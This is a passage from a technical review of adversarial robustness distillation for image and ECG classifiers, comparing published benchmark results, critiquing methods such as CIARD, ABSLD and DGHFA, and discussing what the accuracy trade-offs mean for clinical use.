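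*Improving the Robustness/Accuracy Tradeoff Against Adversarial Attacks Using Information Bottleneck Distillation* (Takahashi, Takeishi and colleagues, 2026) lists results for ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 with a perturbation budget of 8/255. The information-bottleneck methods are IBD, which uses one teacher, and Joint Distillation, which uses two.

| ResNet-18 trained with | Clean | PGD | AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|---|
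| Adversarial training | 83.4% | 51.5% | 47.8% |
| ARD | 84.0% | 52.9% | 50.3% |
| RSLAD | 83.4% | 54.7% | 51.5% |
| B-MTARD | 89.5% | 50.9% | 45.1% |
| IBD | 83.6% | 54.7% | 51.8% |
| Joint Distillation | 84.0% | 54.8% | 51.9% |

Compared with RSLAD, B-MTARD gains 6.1 points of clean accuracy but loses 6.4 points under AutoAttack. That loss puts it below plain adversarial training, which needs no teacher. Under PGD the loss is only 3.8 points, so tests without AutoAttack can make two-teacher methods look more robust than they are.

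*CIARD* (2025) reports results under several attacks, but not under AutoAttack. The clean teacher gives bad answers on attacked images, so CIARD adds a term that rewards the student for disagreeing with the clean teacher on the attacked images that this teacher misclassifies. The robust teacher fails more often as the student improves, a problem IAD also addresses, so CIARD also trains the robust teacher on the adversarial examples after the first 50 of 300 passes. Fixed weights balance the two imitation terms and the disagreement term.

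| CIFAR-10, clean / PGD-20 | ResNet-18 | MobileNetV2 |
|---|---|---|
| RSLAD | 84.0% / 53.9% | 83.2% / 53.3% |
| MTARD | 87.4% / 50.8% | 89.3% / 44.2% |
| B-MTARD | 88.2% / 51.7% | 89.1% / 47.6% |
| CIARD | 88.9% / 51.7% | 89.5% / 47.7% |

CIARD improves clean accuracy over B-MTARD by less than one percentage point and hardly changes robust accuracy. The attacks included Square Attack, one of the four attacks in AutoAttack, but with only 100 queries per image, compared with the 5,000 allowed in AutoAttack.

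CIARD's training attack is another reason to want a stronger test. The attack looks for the point where the student and the clean teacher disagree most. Because the clean teacher is easy to fool, the attack may often succeed by changing the teacher's answer, and the student would then train on examples that are not very hard for it.

Under PGD attack, CIARD students are also less accurate than RSLAD students, by 2.2 points for ResNet-18 and 5.6 points for the smaller MobileNetV2. The larger loss in the smaller model is a drawback for small devices.

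### The information-bottleneck method

An information bottleneck keeps the parts of an input that help predict the label and discards the rest. Measuring that information directly is hard, so IBD approximates it by distillation. The student learns from the robust teacher's soft labels, and on attacked images it also learns to match the teacher's internal activations. Learned weights determine which student layer is matched to which teacher layer.

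Takahashi and colleagues added a clean teacher in two ways. In Double Distillation, it supplies only the soft labels for clean images. In Joint Distillation, the student also copies the clean teacher's internal activations. Both methods keep the weights fixed during training, at 0.9 for attacked images and 0.1 for clean ones.

The clean teacher helps very little. Joint Distillation gains 0.4 points of clean accuracy over IBD and 0.1 under AutoAttack, but takes about 1.5 times as long to train. Takahashi and colleagues base their case on the harmonic mean of the clean and AutoAttack scores, which is low if either score is low. Joint Distillation scores 64.16 and IBD 63.96. But in their own sweep of the weight, IBD scores 64.19 at a weight of 0.85, so a slightly better setting for the one-teacher method removes the advantage.

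Much smaller students, with 1 million parameters, reached 78.9% clean and 44.3% AutoAttack accuracy with IBD, and 79.6% and 43.6% with Joint Distillation. Adding B-MTARD's balancing to the full-sized Joint Distillation student raised clean accuracy to 86.8% but lowered AutoAttack accuracy to 47.1%.

*DARD* (2025) also shows this trade-off. A ResNet-18 trained with a variant called TDARD was 1.9 points more accurate than ARD on clean images but 3.2 points less accurate under AutoAttack. *MMT-ARD* (2025) reports a more favourable result for vision-language models, which match images with text. Under a weak attack, training with two teachers raised robust accuracy by 4.3 points and clean accuracy by 3.5. At a larger attack budget, robustness was about the same as the baseline's and clean accuracy was about 1.6 points higher.

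On small photographs, a second teacher mostly moves a student along the trade-off between accuracy and robustness. ARD can do the same with less computation by giving the true labels some weight.

### Getting more from one teacher

Correcting the teacher's mistakes seems to work better. *Dynamic Guidance Adversarial Distillation with Enhanced Teacher Knowledge* (Park and Min, 2024) splits the training images by whether a single robust teacher classifies the clean version correctly. If it does, the student trains on an attacked version, as in AdaAD. Otherwise, the student trains on the clean version alone. Whenever the teacher gives a wrong class the highest probability, the method swaps that probability with the true class's. For an image of a cat, a teacher output of 60% "dog" and 30% "cat" becomes 60% "cat" and 30% "dog". A final term in the loss keeps the student's outputs on clean and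 attacked images close together.

| CIFAR-10, clean / AutoAttack | ResNet-18 | MobileNetV2 |
|---|---|---|
| RSLAD | 83.6% / 48.5% | 83.2% / 47.2% |
| AdaAD | 86.8% / 50.1% | 86.8% / 48.0% |
| Park and Min's method (DGAD) | 87.6% / 50.6% | 87.2% / 49.2% |

The teacher had 87.2% clean and 51.8% robust accuracy, so the ResNet-18 student slightly beat it on clean images and came within 1.2 points of it under AutoAttack. The student's results are probably due in part to the teacher's clean accuracy, which was about two points higher than that of the robust teacher used for most of the RSLAD and CIARD results. The gain over AdaAD is also small enough that some of it could be due to chance.

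### Weighting several robust teachers

A student could also learn from several robust teachers that resist different attacks. Ullah, Zaidi and Munir (2025), in *Improving Adversarial Robustness Through Adaptive Learning-Driven Multi-Teacher Knowledge Distillation*, trained four copies of a small network, each against a different attack, and distilled them into a student that saw only clean images. For each image, a teacher's weight depends on the cosine similarity between its raw outputs and the student's:

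$$w_i = \frac{1 + \cos(v, z_i)}{\sum_j \left(1 + \cos(v, z_j)\right)}$$

Here $v$ is the student's raw output and $z_i$ is that of teacher $i$. The formula never uses the true label, although Ullah and colleagues describe it as trusting the most reliable teacher. When the student is wrong, the teachers that share its mistake get the most weight. The weights also barely differ when the teachers mostly agree. Similarities of 0.95, 0.90, 0.90 and 0.80 give weights of 26%, 25%, 25% and 24%, which is almost a plain average.

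On MNIST, a set of handwritten digits, their student had 97.7% clean accuracy and 93.0% accuracy under PGD with a budget of 0.1. The best single-teacher student had 90.9% under PGD but only 40.9% under FGSM, a weaker attack, with the same budget. On the similar Fashion-MNIST set, one of the teachers scored higher under attack (97.3%) than on clean images (92.1%), which should not happen because an attacker can always leave the images unchanged. Both results suggest that the attacks were not working properly. The experiments did not include AutoAttack and used only these two very easy datasets, so they are weak evidence about medical images.

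### How a two-point fall can hide a large one

The CIFAR-10 accuracies all count every mistake equally, and the test set has the same number of images in each class. But a clinic usually sees many more healthy patients than ill ones, and missing an illness is usually worse than raising a false alarm.

Suppose a screening programme tests 1,000 patients, of whom 20 are ill. The ordinary model gets 95.8% of them right. A hospital replaces it with a robust student that gets 93.8% right, so there are 20 more mistakes. The effect depends on who the mistakes affect:

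| | Ordinary model | Robust student A | Robust student B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ill patients found, of 20 | 18 | 18 | 8 |
| Healthy patients cleared, of 980 | 940 | 920 | 930 |
| Overall accuracy | 95.8% | 93.8% | 93.8% |
| Sensitivity | 90% | 90% | 40% |
| Balanced accuracy | 93.0% | 91.9% | 67.4% |

Student A sends 20 more healthy people for follow-up tests. Student B misses ten more ill patients, and its sensitivity, the share of ill patients it finds, falls from 90% to 40%. Overall accuracy doesn't show this difference. A model that labeled everyone healthy would have an accuracy of 98%, higher than all three models.

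A hospital could lower student B's threshold for calling a patient ill and find more of the 20, but it would get more false alarms. A fair comparison therefore sets both models to the same sensitivity and counts the false alarms.

### Protecting the worst class

Robust training does tend to hurt some classes much more than others. Zhao, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Class-wise Fair Adversarial Training via Anti-Bias Soft Label Distillation*, report both the average and the worst of CIFAR-10's ten classes:

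| ResNet-18 trained with | Clean, average | Clean, worst class | AutoAttack, average | AutoAttack, worst class |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 94.6% | 86.3% | 0% | 0% |
| Adversarial training | 84.0% | 63.9% | 46.4% | 16.8% |
| RSLAD | 82.9% | 66.3% | 51.3% | 25.5% |
| Fair-ARD | 83.8% | 69.4% | 48.0% | 25.1% |
| ABSLD | 83.0% | 68.1% | 50.3% | 31.0% |

Adversarial training lowers average clean accuracy by 10.5 points and the worst class's clean accuracy by 22.4 points. Showing the student equal numbers of images from each class doesn't solve this. *FERD* (2025) tested students trained on class-balanced synthetic images, and their strong and weak classes still matched their teacher's.

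Fair-ARD gives more weight in the loss to classes whose images it estimates to be, on average, closer to the boundary where the student's prediction would change. *Revisiting Adversarial Robustness Distillation from the Perspective of Robust Fairness* (Yue et al., 2023) reports that this improved worst-class AutoAttack accuracy by up to 12.3% over earlier distillation methods, but the gain depends on the comparison. In the table, Fair-ARD's worst-class accuracy is no better than RSLAD's, and its average accuracy is three points lower. With MobileNetV2 as the student, however, Fair-ARD raises worst-class accuracy from 23.9% to 27.6%.

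Anti-Bias Soft Label Distillation (ABSLD) leaves the weights alone and changes the soft labels. It builds on RSLAD but gives the teacher a separate temperature $\tau_k$ for each class $k$, and updates it after every pass through the data:

$$\tau_k \leftarrow \tau_k - \eta\,\frac{R_k - \bar{R}}{\max_j |R_j - \bar{R}|}$$

Here $R_k$ is the student's average loss on class $k$, $\bar{R}$ is the mean over all classes, and $\eta$ starts at 0.1. Suppose the mean loss is 1.2, cats have the loss furthest from the mean at 2.0, and frogs have a loss of 1.0. The temperature for cats then falls by 0.1, and the temperature for frogs rises by 0.025. All temperatures start at 1, and for CIFAR-10 they stay between 0.5 and 5.

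A lower temperature makes the labels sharper. The earlier soft label for a cat, (0.70, 0.25, 0.05), becomes about (0.88, 0.11, 0.005) at a temperature of 0.5 and (0.54, 0.32, 0.14) at 2. Using sharper labels for the classes where the student does badly gives those classes more influence on training. ABSLD keeps a second set of temperatures for clean images, because a class that is easy to recognize in clean images can be hard to recognize under attack.

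Zhao and colleagues first tested the underlying idea without a teacher. They used adversarial training with smoothed labels, making the labels sharper for hard classes and softer for easy ones. PGD accuracy on the two hardest classes rose from 24.2% to 30.2% and from 30.9% to 39.1%, and the average hardly changed.

Distillation with ABSLD raises worst-class accuracy under AutoAttack by 5.5 points over RSLAD for ResNet-18 and by 6.4 points for MobileNetV2 (from 23.9% to 30.3%). Average accuracy falls by one point and two points, respectively. That seems a good exchange for medicine, where the worst class may be the one that matters most, although 31% accuracy is still very poor for any class.

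Sharpening could cause problems in a hospital because it also strengthens the teacher's mistakes. The theory behind ABSLD assumes that the teacher is right, but if the teacher gives an ill patient a 60% chance of being healthy, a temperature of 0.5 raises this to 69%. Lee and Chung's results also suggest that confident labels can make a small student memorise images it cannot learn robustly, and those images are probably common in the hardest classes. The benchmarks that Zhao and colleagues used have equal numbers of images per class, so they test ABSLD on hard classes but not on rare ones, such as an uncommon type of heartbeat.

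### Is the trade worth it in a clinic?

One view is that a clinic should not accept more mistakes on ordinary patients to gain protection from attacks that hardly ever happen. In the MedMNIST results for tissue slides, robust training lowered accuracy by 12.5 points on clean images and raised it by 57.5 points under AutoAttack. By a rough calculation, attackers would have to alter about 18% of all images for the robust network to be more accurate overall. For retinal scans, the figure is about 15%. Nobody has credibly documented an attack on a working clinical model, so this view is clearly right as far as average accuracy is concerned.

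However, an average may be the wrong measure of an attack, because someone committing insurance fraud would choose which cases to alter, and a few altered cases could do serious harm. The accuracy lost to robustness also varied across the five tasks, and was as low as two points in one of them. But a hospital that mainly fears tampering could instead use the digital fingerprints that Finlayson and colleagues proposed, which don't reduce accuracy.

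The opposing view is that robust features also help with ordinary changes in data, which every hospital has. By the same calculation, the robust network would be better overall if about 37% of tissue slides, or 24% of retinal scans, were as badly damaged as those in MedMNIST-C. A clinic with an old scanner or careless slide preparation could conceivably reach that level. But the robust network would get only 45.8% balanced accuracy on the damaged slides, so the clinic would do better to reject and repeat those images.

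The evidence for this view also has a large gap, because Mouton and colleagues did not train any ordinary network on noisy, blurred or low-contrast images. They acknowledge that doing so might shrink the robust network's advantage. Such training takes much less computation than adversarial training and may reduce clean accuracy less. The study also used artificially damaged images and tested neither scans from a different hospital nor distilled students. Until someone runs these tests, a clinic worried about changes in its data should try ordinary training with damaged images first. A clinic that chooses a robust student should compare its sensitivity for each diagnosis with that of the model it replaces.

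## Distilled robust models for medical images

Almost all the distillation scores so far come from small photographs. *DGHFA* (Xiao, Wu and colleagues, 2025) is the fullest attempt yet to distil robust students for medical images. Under AutoAttack at 8/255, its ResNet-18 students kept 86.3% accuracy on tissue slides and 68.4% on chest X-rays, compared with 54.0% for the best distilled ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 at the same perturbation budget. But the medical scores are probably inflated, because an undefended network also did surprisingly well in the same tests.

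### Distilling a medical vision-language model

The teachers are two vision-language models, Conch for pathology and CXR-CLIP for chest X-rays. Each has an image encoder that turns a picture into a list of numbers and a text encoder that does the same for a phrase. To classify a slide, the model compares the picture's numbers with those for "a photo of" followed by each class name, and picks the closest match.

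Xiao and colleagues replaced the teacher's image encoder with a ResNet-18 and kept its text encoder. They used CRC100K, a set of about 107,000 small images of bowel tissue in nine classes, and RSNA, a set of about 30,000 chest X-rays in two classes.

Most adversarial distillation starts from a robust teacher. Xiao and colleagues avoided this because adversarial training might damage the general knowledge of a large pretrained model. Their student learns from five loss terms:

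1. cross-entropy with the true label on the clean image;
2. cross-entropy with the true label on an attacked image, made with ten steps of PGD against the student;
3. the KL divergence from the teacher's output on the clean image;
4. a term that matches the teacher's gradients;
5. a term that keeps the student's internal features similar on clean and attacked images.

The second term is ordinary adversarial training, so the student could become fairly robust without a teacher.

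The gradient term gives some images more weight than others:

$$\left(\alpha(x) + \phi\,\tau_c\right)\left\|g_S(x) - g_T(x)\right\|_2^2, \qquad \alpha(x) = 1 - \max_k T_k(x)$$

Here $g_S$ and $g_T$ are the gradients of the student's and teacher's losses, and $T_k(x)$ is the teacher's probability for class $k$. The weight $\tau_c$ depends on the image's class $c$, and $\phi = 2$ worked best. If the teacher gives its top class 95% for one image and 40% for another, $\alpha$ is 0.05 for the first and 0.60 for the second. Adding the class weight makes this difference matter less, since with $\tau_c = 1$ the total weights are 2.05 and 2.60.

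The feature term uses attacked images of several strengths, taken from different points along the PGD path. The weight of strength $s$ after $t$ of $T$ passes through the data is

$$w_{s,t} = \frac{e^{\beta s t/T}}{\sum_{s'} e^{\beta s' t/T}}, \qquad \beta = 2$$

With six attack strengths, numbered 1 to 6, each starts with a weight of 17%, and the strongest rises to 63% halfway through training and 86% at the end. The formula never favours mild attacks, although Xiao and colleagues describe the schedule as favouring them at first. Robust accuracy stopped improving beyond about six strengths.

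### Scores on tissue slides and chest X-rays

Each cell gives clean accuracy and then AutoAttack accuracy at 8/255. All the students are ResNet-18 networks.

| | Tissue slides | Chest X-rays |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 92.7% / 44.5% | 78.2% / 29.5% |
| Adversarial training | 75.8% / 62.7% | 70.2% / 46.7% |
| CTRW (no teacher) | 86.9% / 72.4% | 74.9% / 54.5% |
| TRADES (no teacher) | 87.5% / 79.5% | 78.5% / 60.5% |
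| RSLAD | 90.5% / 83.7% | 81.3% / 63.6% |
| AdaAD | 93.2% / 84.5% | 83.2% / 66.9% |
| DGHFA | 95.8% / 86.3% | 85.4% / 68.4% |
| Teacher, not fine-tuned | 79.8% / 50.6% | 80.2% / 40.3% |
| Teacher, fine-tuned | 97.3% / 63.6% | 89.5% / 54.5% |

Under AutoAttack, DGHFA beats AdaAD, the best of the older methods, by 1.8 points on slides and 1.5 on X-rays. The abstract reports gains of 2.3 and 1.7 points, which match the averages over four attacks, three of them weaker than AutoAttack.

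DGHFA's lead may be even smaller. In their published reply to the reviewers, Xiao and colleagues reported that SmaraAD, a 2024 method, scored 85.5% on the tissue slides. They promised to add this score to the results table, but the final table omits it. DGHFA leads SmaraAD by 0.8 points, and the paper doesn't report how much scores vary between runs.

The text also misreports the strongest method without a teacher. It gives CTRW's score on the tissue slides as 79.5%, but in the table that is the score for TRADES, and CTRW scored 72.4%. Xiao and colleagues add to the confusion by listing TRADES as a distillation method, although it needs no teacher. DGHFA therefore beats the strongest method without a teacher by 6.8 points on the slides, whereas a comparison with CTRW would give a lead of 13.9 points.

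The adversarial training baseline looks weak too. It trails TRADES by 17 points on the tissue slides, while Li and colleagues found a 1.4-point gap for MobileNetV2 on CIFAR-10. Poor tuning could explain the larger gap.

DGHFA's clean accuracy is unusually high for a robust model. The student beats the ordinarily trained ResNet-18 by 3.1 points on slides and 7.2 on X-rays, whereas robust training normally lowers clean accuracy. The teacher's extensive medical pretraining could help, as could the fact that adversarial training doesn't always reduce accuracy on X-rays. Dong and colleagues found that adversarial training with a budget of 4/255 raised a chest X-ray classifier's clean AUROC from 0.710 to 0.736. But Xiao and colleagues did not report ordinary distillation from the same teachers, so the table doesn't show how much clean accuracy the student lost by being trained for robustness.

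It is also unclear what the older methods learned from. Xiao and colleagues appear to have used the pretrained teachers without fine-tuning, and Conch then classifies only 79.8% of the slides correctly. RSLAD and AdaAD train only on the teacher's outputs, yet their students reached 90.5% and 93.2%. A student can correct some of its teacher's mistakes, but probably not enough to gain 13 points. Xiao and colleagues more likely fine-tuned the teacher first or added true labels to these methods.

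About 6,000 of the 26,684 X-rays in RSNA's public training set show signs of pneumonia. On test images with the same proportion of pneumonia cases, a program that always answered "no pneumonia" would score about 77% with or without an attack, which is higher than the student's 68.4%. Xiao and colleagues may have balanced the two classes, but they report neither the proportion nor the sensitivity.

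### Undefended models should score near zero

The most worrying number in the table is the 44.5% for ordinary training. A network with no defence should lose almost all its accuracy under AutoAttack at 8/255, as such networks did in several independent tests on medical images.

Mouton and colleagues provide the closest comparison, because the tissue slides in MedMNIST are shrunken copies of the CRC100K images. Their undefended networks kept at most 0.04% accuracy under AutoAttack on these slides and on four other tasks, including pneumonia X-rays. Their perturbation budget was 4/255, half that of Xiao and colleagues.

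Dong and colleagues tested an undefended ResNet-18, the same architecture as the DGHFA student, at the same 8/255. Under AutoAttack, its accuracy was 0.0% on retinal scans, 1.6% on skin photographs with two classes, and 0.1% on skin photographs with three. Even at 1/255, the two-class skin model's accuracy was only 36.9%, less than the tissue model supposedly kept at 8/255. On chest X-rays they used PGD and measured AUROC, which fell from 0.71 to 0.12. A score that far below 0.5 means the attack had mostly reversed the ranking of ill and healthy patients.

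Neethunath, Gladston Raj and Pradeepan (2025), in *Adversarial Robustness of Deep Learning in Medical Imaging*, got similar results on skin photographs at 4/255, using two of AutoAttack's four attacks. The accuracy of ResNet-50 and MobileNetV2 fell to 0.0%, and ConvNeXt, the most robust undefended network, kept 12.7%. This source is weaker because one of the adversarially trained networks scored 82.7% under FGSM but only 60.2% on clean images, which suggests a fault somewhere in the tests.

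The undefended tissue model most likely kept 44.5% accuracy because of an error in how Xiao and colleagues ran the attacks, such as changing the pixels by less than the stated budget. Mouton and colleagues' findings rule out the images as the cause. Gradient masking alone is also unlikely to explain it, because AutoAttack includes Square Attack, which doesn't use gradients. On its own, Square Attack reduced the accuracy of Dong and colleagues' undefended ResNet-18 to between 0.0% and 2.9% at 8/255.

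The fine-tuned teachers point the same way. They had no adversarial training either, but they score 63.6% and 54.5%.

If the attacks were too weak, every robust accuracy in the table is too high. The ranking of the methods might still hold, since all of them underwent the same tests. But the 86.3% can't be compared with results from other papers, and a hospital shouldn't treat it as a measure of safety. Mouton and colleagues' TRADES network had 57.5% robust accuracy on the shrunken slides at 4/255, while Xiao and colleagues report 79.5% for TRADES at 8/255. Differences in image size and test slides could explain some of that gap, but probably not a higher score at twice the perturbation size.

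### Formulas that don't work as written

Another problem is that the gradient term is undefined as printed. It subtracts the teacher's gradient from the student's, and each gradient has one number for every weight in the image encoder. A ResNet-18 has about 11 million weights and Conch's image encoder has about 86 million, so the gradients have different lengths and can't be subtracted.

Xiao and colleagues may have meant gradients with respect to the pixels. They label the gradients "image gradient" in their diagram, and both networks have the same 150,528 input values for a 224-by-224 colour image. If so, their method is close to that of Shao and colleagues, who also matched input gradients.

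The reason for copying these gradients is also doubtful. Xiao and colleagues argue that a pretrained model's gradients naturally highlight edges, textures and other signs that a clinician would look for. Mouton and colleagues mapped the pixel gradients of a robust network and an ordinary one on a CT slice of a kidney. The robust network's gradients concentrated on the relevant anatomy and stayed stable under attack, while the ordinary network's looked almost like noise and changed markedly. The teachers in DGHFA are ordinary networks, so their gradients may be a poor guide.

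The class weight $\tau_c$ seems to have the wrong sign. After each update it becomes

$$\tau_c \leftarrow \tau_c - \gamma\,\frac{R_c - \bar{R}}{\max_k |R_k - \bar{R}|}, \qquad \gamma = 0.1$$

where $R_c$ is the student's average loss on attacked images of class $c$ and $\bar{R}$ is the mean over all classes. This is ABSLD's rule for its temperatures, where the minus sign correctly gives hard classes sharper labels. In DGHFA, $\tau_c$ multiplies the loss, so the minus sign gives hard classes less weight, when the stated aim is to give them more.

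The hardest class's weight falls by 0.1 at every update, so with one update per pass it could fall by 5 over the 50 passes of training. The paper gives no starting value or lower limit, so the weight could turn negative, which would reward the student for moving away from the teacher's gradients.

One reviewer asked how a higher risk leads to a higher weight. Xiao and colleagues answered that vulnerable classes automatically receive larger weights, and that the risk is the teacher's error on attacked images. But the printed formula uses the student's error and still has the minus sign.

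These could all be mistakes in the write-up, and the code itself could be correct. In the ablation on tissue slides, adding the gradient term improved robust accuracy, as did adding the weights and the feature term. But the paper's conference page doesn't link to any code, so outsiders can't easily check what the team ran.

### How small is the student?

Conch's image encoder has about eight times as many weights as a ResNet-18. The reduction is much smaller for the X-ray student, whose teacher was a SwinTiny with about 28 million weights, or about 2.5 times as many as the student. The paper calls this teacher a ViT-Tiny, but that network has about half as many weights as a ResNet-18 and would be smaller than the student. Xiao and colleagues confirmed that the teacher was a SwinTiny after a reviewer spotted the error.

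The same reviewer asked for a smaller student, such as MobileNet, and asked why the text encoder stayed at full size. The answer to the second question is convincing. A medical classifier has a fixed list of classes, so a hospital can compute the embedding of each class name once and store it. The device then runs only the image encoder.

Xiao and colleagues gave a weaker answer about the student model. They said they chose ResNet-18 for a fair comparison with other methods and that DGHFA would also work with MobileNet, but they gave no results for MobileNet. On CIFAR-10, MobileNetV2 students usually score one or two points below ResNet-18 students under AutoAttack, and the gap could be larger or smaller on medical images. The paper also reports no latency, the time a model takes to process an image, although its case for distillation is that large models are too slow for clinics.

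### Robust to wrong labels

Other medical papers use "robust" for different properties. Jaiswal, Ashutosh and colleagues (2022) designed *RoS-KD* to train students that tolerate wrong labels in the training data. Such errors are common in large X-ray collections because software often extracts the labels from radiologists' reports.

RoS-KD trains five teachers with different architectures, each on a different but overlapping part of the data, so that they pick up different labelling errors but all learn the real signs of disease. At each training step, it weights the teachers randomly, so that one usually dominates. It averages the student's parameters over many points in training to keep any single teacher from having too much influence.

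Jaiswal and colleagues tested a ResNet-18 student on 25,331 skin images and 112,120 chest X-rays. They report the F1 score, which combines the share of true cases found with the share of positive predictions that are correct. On skin images, RoS-KD scored 0.716, compared with 0.658 for the same network without a teacher and 0.694 for five equally weighted teachers. On chest X-rays, the scores were 0.349, 0.299 and 0.308, in the same order.

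These gains don't directly measure how well the student tolerates wrong labels. Jaiswal and colleagues didn't add known errors to the labels and measure the effect on the student, and the X-ray test images come from the same automatically labelled collection as the training images.

They did attack the students, though none of the training used adversarial examples:

| F1 score | Before attack | FGSM | PGD |
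|---|---|---|---|
| Skin images, equal teachers | 0.694 | 0.385 | 0.309 |
| Skin images, RoS-KD | 0.716 | 0.447 | 0.354 |
| Chest X-rays, comparison model | 0.329 | 0.152 | 0.139 |
| Chest X-rays, RoS-KD | 0.349 | 0.194 | 0.182 |

The X-ray comparison model is supposed to be the one with five equal teachers, but its scores before the attack are those of the student with one teacher.

RoS-KD does better in every row, yet PGD still halves its scores. The attack was also mild. It limited the perturbation's overall length to 128/255, or about 0.5. Spread evenly over a 224-by-224 colour image, that changes each value by about a third of one brightness step. A limit of 8/255 per value allows a perturbation about 24 times as long. A model that loses half its F1 score to such a small change is not robust in the sense of adversarial training, although Jaiswal and colleagues call their students "highly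 robust".

### Robust to noise in the picture

*Exploring lightweight knowledge distillation with adversarial attack* (Dang, Nie and colleagues, 2026) describes KDLight, which marks the coronary arteries in X-ray images of the heart. This task is segmentation, in which the model labels every pixel instead of the whole image. The student has 14.6 million parameters and needs 21 billion operations per image, compared with 130.9 million parameters and 354 billion operations for the teacher.

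The "adversarial attack" in the title is a module that learns to add noise. It takes an image and one of four kinds of disturbance: Gaussian noise, uniform noise, impulse noise (isolated wrong pixels) or misalignment. It then produces a noise pattern for that image. Its loss falls as the next network's error rises:

$$L_{atk} = \frac{1}{\text{error} + 0.1}$$

The module therefore learns noise that is difficult for the network, which should be harder than random noise. Unlike PGD perturbations, these are visible, have no stated budget and are meant to imitate faulty sensors and patient movement. The altered images also go only to the teacher. The student receives the original images, so it can learn about noise only through the teacher, and that kind of transfer proved fragile on CIFAR-10.

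Dang and colleagues tested KDLight on 130 public images and on 7,824 images from 486 hospital patients. On the public set, adding the noise module raised sensitivity from 87.6% to 90.8% and the F1 score from 86.0% to 87.5%. They report no results for FGSM, PGD or AutoAttack attacks, or for images with the four kinds of noise. The gain is therefore evidence that the module improves accuracy on ordinary images, probably by reducing overfitting, but not that it makes the model robust to attacks.

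Some of the figures can't be right. The main results table gives the full model an F1 score of 88.5% on the public set, a point higher than in the ablation table. It also lists 98.4% accuracy with 90.8% sensitivity and 78.9% specificity (the share of background pixels that the model correctly leaves unmarked). Accuracy is a weighted average of sensitivity and specificity, so it can't be higher than both. The formula printed for sensitivity is the one for precision, but if the 90.8% is precision, vessels would have to fill more than 90% of the image for the figures to be consistent.

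A model that Dang and colleagues trained on the public images had a sensitivity of 78.4% on the hospital's images, compared with 87.9% for a model trained on the hospital's own. Differences in how the two sets were annotated probably contributed to the gap.

Dong and colleagues ran a PGD attack at 8/255 on a network that outlines lungs in chest X-rays. Its Dice score (the same measure as F1) fell from 0.99 to 0.25. After adversarial training, the score was 0.98 on clean images and 0.86 under the same attack. So adversarial training can protect a segmentation model, at least for large, simple shapes like lungs, though thin arteries could be harder.

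### How much medical evidence exists

Very little research covers distilled robust models for medical images. Dong and colleagues' survey, which covers work up to September 2024, names only two medical studies of distillation for adversarial robustness, RoS-KD and one that applies defensive distillation to brain tumours. Wrong labels leave the images unchanged, so RoS-KD's noisy labels do not simulate adversarial examples, although the survey describes them that way.

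*SEDA* (Imam et al., 2023) combines defensive distillation with adversarial training to detect tuberculosis on chest X-rays. It reports a model 70 times lighter and 9% more robust than SEViT, an earlier defence based on a vision transformer. Defensive distillation has a history of gradient masking, so the robustness gain needs especially careful testing.

DGHFA and SEDA seem to be the only published studies that combine distillation with adversarial training for medical images. Dang and colleagues' method raised the F1 score of a MobileNetV3 student from 78.4% to 80.8% on the public heart images, but they didn't test the student against adversarial attacks. No study seems to have used AutoAttack to test a student of that size trained by adversarial distillation on medical images. The same is true of medical segmentation.

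Results without distillation suggest that small students need the help. Dong and colleagues adversarially trained three networks and tested them at 8/255. Each cell gives clean and AutoAttack accuracy:

| Network | Retinal scans, four classes | Skin photographs, three classes |
|---|---|---|
| WideResNet-28-10 | 57.9% / 41.5% | 62.4% / 31.8% |
| ResNet-18 | 46.7% / 28.3% | 52.0% / 20.9% |
| MobileNetV2 | 44.9% / 24.2% | 50.6% / 23.2% |

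Random guessing would score 25% on the retinal scans and 33% on the skin photographs, so the MobileNetV2 is no better than guessing under attack in either task. Neethunath and colleagues got an even lower score on skin photographs, 0.15% at 4/255, though they trained their MobileNetV2 at only 2/255. Small datasets are part of the problem, since the retinal task had 960 training images.

The WideResNet is more robust than the MobileNetV2 by 17 points on retinal scans and 9 points on skin photographs. ARD added about 3.5 points over adversarial training on CIFAR-10. A similar gain here would close about a fifth of the retinal gap and leave the MobileNetV2 barely above guessing. A smaller perturbation budget would be a more realistic target. At 2/255, the adversarially trained ResNet-18 kept 41.3% on retinal scans and 43.7% on skin photographs.

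Robust medical teachers are also becoming available. Dong and colleagues adversarially fine-tuned a vision-language model on chest X-rays and tested it on three collections not used in training. With the best of three training methods, its AUROC on CheXpert was 0.87 on clean images and 0.69 under 20-step PGD. On the other two collections, its AUROC under attack was between 0.50 and 0.55, close to chance. Nobody seems to have distilled a model like this into a small student yet.

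## Distilled robust models for heart and other body signals

An electrocardiogram (ECG) records the voltage the heart produces at the skin. A classifier receives it as a list of numbers, about 320 for one heartbeat or 9,000 for half a minute, compared with 50,176 for the X-ray in the opening example. Because the signals are so short, the networks that classify them can be tiny.

Only two studies seem to have trained ECG classifiers with both distillation and adversarial examples. One produced a student with fewer than 5,000 parameters. The other used a teacher and student of the same size and gained about two points over adversarial training alone.

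### Why PGD looks wrong on an ECG

Because PGD moves every value by the same amount at each step, many values end up shifted up or down by the full budget. This looks like faint grain in a photograph, but on an ECG, which people read as a thin line, it adds small square steps that a heart doesn't produce.

Han, Hu and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples for Electrocardiograms*, showed clinicians 100 pairs of traces, each with a real ECG and its PGD version. The clinicians picked out the altered one 95% of the time. Han's team then designed smooth adversarial perturbation (SAP), which works as follows:

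1. Run 20 steps of ordinary PGD on the ECG, with a budget of 10 and a step size of 1, and keep the resulting perturbation $\theta$.
2. Smooth $\theta$ with five Gaussian kernels, which replace each value with a weighted average of its neighbours. The kernels are 5 to 19 values wide. Average the five results and add them to the original ECG.
3. Run the network on the new ECG, and compute how its loss depends on each value of $\theta$ before smoothing.
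4. Move each value of $\theta$ by 1 to raise the loss, and cut off anything beyond ±10.
5. Repeat steps 2 to 4 until $\theta$ has had 40 updates.

The altered ECG is

$$x_{adv}(\theta) = x + \frac{1}{5}\sum_{i=1}^{5} \theta \circledast K(s_i, \sigma_i)$$

where $K(s_i, \sigma_i)$ is a kernel of width $s_i$ and spread $\sigma_i$, and $\circledast$ is the smoothing operation.

If $\theta$ jumps from −10 to +10 between two neighbouring points, the narrowest kernel turns the jump into −10, −8.9, −4.0, 4.0, 8.9, 10, and the wider kernels spread it out further. But if $\theta$ alternates between +10 and −10 at every point, the same narrow kernel shrinks its magnitude to about 0.2. Smoothing a finished PGD perturbation could therefore remove the part that fooled the network. SAP avoids this by searching for perturbations that still fool the network after smoothing.

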